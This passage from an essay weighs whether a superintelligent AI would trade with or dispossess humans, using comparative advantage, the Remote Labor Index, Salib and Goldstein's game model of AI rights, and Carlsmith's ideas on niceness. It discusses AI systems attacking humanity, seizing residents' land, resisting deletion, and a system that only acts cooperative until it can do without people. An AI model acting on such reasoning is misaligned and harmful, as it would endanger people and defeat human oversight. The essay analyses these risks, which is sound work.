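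We couldn't get this work from ants by force, which would leave us with only dead ants and a few crumbs. Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return, and because an ant may not remember a deal for five minutes. A superintelligence would not have these problems with us. We also wouldn't need to understand its most advanced ideas to make a deal with it, just as ants wouldn't need to understand mortgages to understand an offer of honey in the garden if their colony leaves the kitchen.

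This is a good correction to the comparison. Having power over someone doesn't make that person useless, and a thief can't steal services. But Grace also concedes that machines may eventually do everything humans can do, and that we would then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. The only service we could still offer would be getting out of the way. She counts it as a gain from trade if the ants leave the house and we don't slaughter them. For the residents, that would mean giving up their valley in return for their lives. They would certainly prefer this to dying there, but it is the same choice a robber gives his victims.

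Economists have a more general reason to expect trade between unequal partners, called comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour the system could either design chips worth 1,000 units or splice 100 cables, while a resident can splice 10 cables but cannot design chips. Although the system splices ten times faster, splicing 10 cables would take it six minutes, in which it could have designed chips worth 100 units. It therefore gains by hiring her if she will do the work for less than 100 units.

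Salib and Goldstein (2026) rely on this idea in their law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that AI labour may become so valuable that AIs would pass less valuable tasks to humans even after surpassing them at everything. In the example, if the system became ten times better at designing chips and no better at splicing, the most it would pay the resident for an hour's work would rise from 100 units to 1,000.

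The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the system having no other way to get cables spliced. If it can build a simple robot that splices 10 cables for 20 units, it will never pay her more than 20 for the same work. She also needs food, water and somewhere to live. If the land and power that support her for an hour could instead produce 150 units of computing, supporting her takes more than she earns, even at the old rate. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

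Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading when each side keeps what it owns, but it doesn't show that trading is better than taking. The resident's most valuable possession to the system may be the ground under her house. In the model, her skill with cables helps explain why cooperation is worth 60, but it cannot stop *S* from rising to 240.

### How quickly the need for human work is shrinking

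*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offers one measure of how far AI can replace human labour. It uses 240 projects, including floor plans, animations, games and data analysis, mostly from freelancers who had already done them for pay. Half took a human more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100. AI agents received the same instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

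In November 2026, the figure was 41.3 per cent, according to a results table on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The next-best model in the table scored 21.3 per cent, so about half of the rise came with a single release. A superintelligence would presumably do much better. These results suggest that any safety people have because machines cannot do their computer work may not last long.

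However, the index covers only part of what the system in the valley would need. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, teamwork and projects that involve dealing with a client, and they point out that an AI could score 100 per cent and still do worse than humans at work they did not test. The index covers work like drawing a data centre's floor plan, but not pouring its foundations. AI is showing signs of progress on physical work too. In Anthropic's test of robot control, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent and its predecessor 27.6 per cent, although the robots were simulated.

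The score also doesn't show how many people a company could do without. A client who gives an agent 100 projects and gets 41 good results still has to find out which 41 they are. In 2025, many of the agents' failures came from being unable to verify and correct their own work. If this weakness lasted, a system would still need people to check its work after it no longer needed them to produce it. A rising score suggests that agents are getting better at checking, but the index doesn't measure that separately.

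Its scores also have no bearing on permission. An agent that completed all 240 projects perfectly would not have gained a single vote in the valley. Whether the residents can still refuse depends on their laws, who enforces them and whether the system can overpower the enforcers. The need for permission could therefore outlast the need for labour by decades, or disappear overnight while thousands of electricians were still at work.

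### Whether legal rights for AI could keep the peace

If distrust makes a system more likely to attack, people could try to give it reasons to trust them. An AI is now the property of the company that made it. It cannot own anything or enforce a contract, and the company is allowed to delete it. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts humans and capable AIs with conflicting goals in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

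In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. They take an attack to mean a permanent defeat of the other side, since anything less would invite revenge. Neither side could enforce a treaty against attacking, because if an AI broke a promise not to destroy humanity, no court and perhaps no people would be left to hold it to that promise.

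They also doubt that giving AIs a right not to be deleted would be enough. Suppose this right obliges humans to leave an AI 1,500 of the 5,000 they could have taken from it. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999, no division gives both sides what they need. The AI has to receive more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, which leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they get from peace. And since everything this right gives the AI comes out of what humans would otherwise get, the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep respecting the right.

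Their own proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In the model, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but peaceful partners can repeat it. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

The proposal would make several numbers in the valley more favourable. If the system could keep what it earned, cooperation would be worth the full 60 to it. It would also have property to lose, so the residents could sue it for a cracked wall and collect damages. Salib and Goldstein note that a fine can deter an AI that owns property, while punishment cannot deter one that already expects people to delete it.

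But peace is less secure than the figure of 1,667 suggests. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting (counting later gains for less) and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is small. Suppose each exchange has a one in a thousand chance of being the last, perhaps because one side may soon be able to do without the other. Each side can then expect about 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000 in total, so attacking for 5,000 looks better from the start. With their numbers, trade is worth more than attacking only if that chance is below six in 10,000.

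Even without discounting, their solved game has another stable outcome, in which both sides attack. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. So legal rights would make peace possible, but each side would also have to believe that the other had chosen it. Salib and Goldstein think law could help by giving everyone the same expectations, which seems right as long as both sides think the law will last.

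Some evidence from human conflicts supports the idea that trade prevents violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other centuries ago have had less religious violence in modern times. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. There are well-known exceptions, such as Britain and Germany, which were major trading partners in 1913 and at war a year later. More importantly, none of these groups expected that it would soon be able to do all the work of the group it traded with.

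Salib and Goldstein intend their proposal to restrain AIs of moderate power, for which a war with humanity would be risky. They accept that a system strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from us, although they think comparative advantage could keep even some superintelligences from reaching that point.

The model also treats humanity as a single player, which is a further problem for the residents. Humanity as a whole might trade peacefully with the system for a century and sell it the valley as part of that trade. The system would pay the government, the government would order the residents to leave, and the courts would enforce the contract. Property rights would help residents who own their homes only if the law also protected them from the government. Otherwise, the system and the government would both be satisfied with a deal that excluded the residents and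 came at their expense.

### Norms between agents who want different things

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, looks for guidance in the norms by which people with different values already live together. He imagines a community of kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and spend their own money filling their garages with them. Their neighbours may find this a sad waste, but in a liberal society it is no more their business than stamp collecting. Such a society asks people to respect boundaries such as one another's bodies, homes and property, but not to want the same things.

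The system wrongs the valley's residents by how it pursues its strange final goal. If it had bought an empty plateau and covered that with data centres instead, it would have had the same goal and would not have wronged them by pursuing it there. Carlsmith does think it would matter if nearly all the resources of the future went into something as worthless as paperclips, even if this violated nobody's rights. But he thinks killing people or taking what is theirs justifies a much stronger response than that loss would.

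What he calls niceness goes further than observing boundaries to keep the peace. A nice agent gives other people's preferences some weight for their own sake. The residents' wish to stay would then be a reason not to make them leave, even if they could neither cut a cable nor win an argument. This comes close to respect, and it would apply even to Hume's powerless creatures.

Carlsmith also thinks such norms have practical benefits, since people waste less on conflict when their boundaries are secure, and tolerant societies attract talent. He grants that these benefits often depend on the parties having "broadly comparable levels of power", but he doesn't dismiss them, because there may be important stages on the way to much more powerful AI in which neither side can count on defeating the other. During those stages, offering AIs a fair share in the future could give them a reason to work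 with humans. He leaves open how such an offer would work, and says this tolerance would not extend to systems that want to murder people or keep slaves.

He adds that niceness came from a long history in which humans often did better by cooperating with those around them, and came to value some of the habits involved for their own sake. Many people now keep promises to the dying, for example, even though the dying will never know. So values that arose from needing others can outlast the need. Perhaps a system trained while it still needed people could acquire respect for them as a final goal in a similar way.

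Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's contrary view that niceness is "very contingent and specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures". The system's need for people during its training doesn't settle the question. Training that rewarded cooperation while it was useful could produce a system that valued the residents, or one that had become very good at telling when cooperation is useful. Both systems would treat the electricians well, and the difference between them might not appear until the robots could do the wiring.
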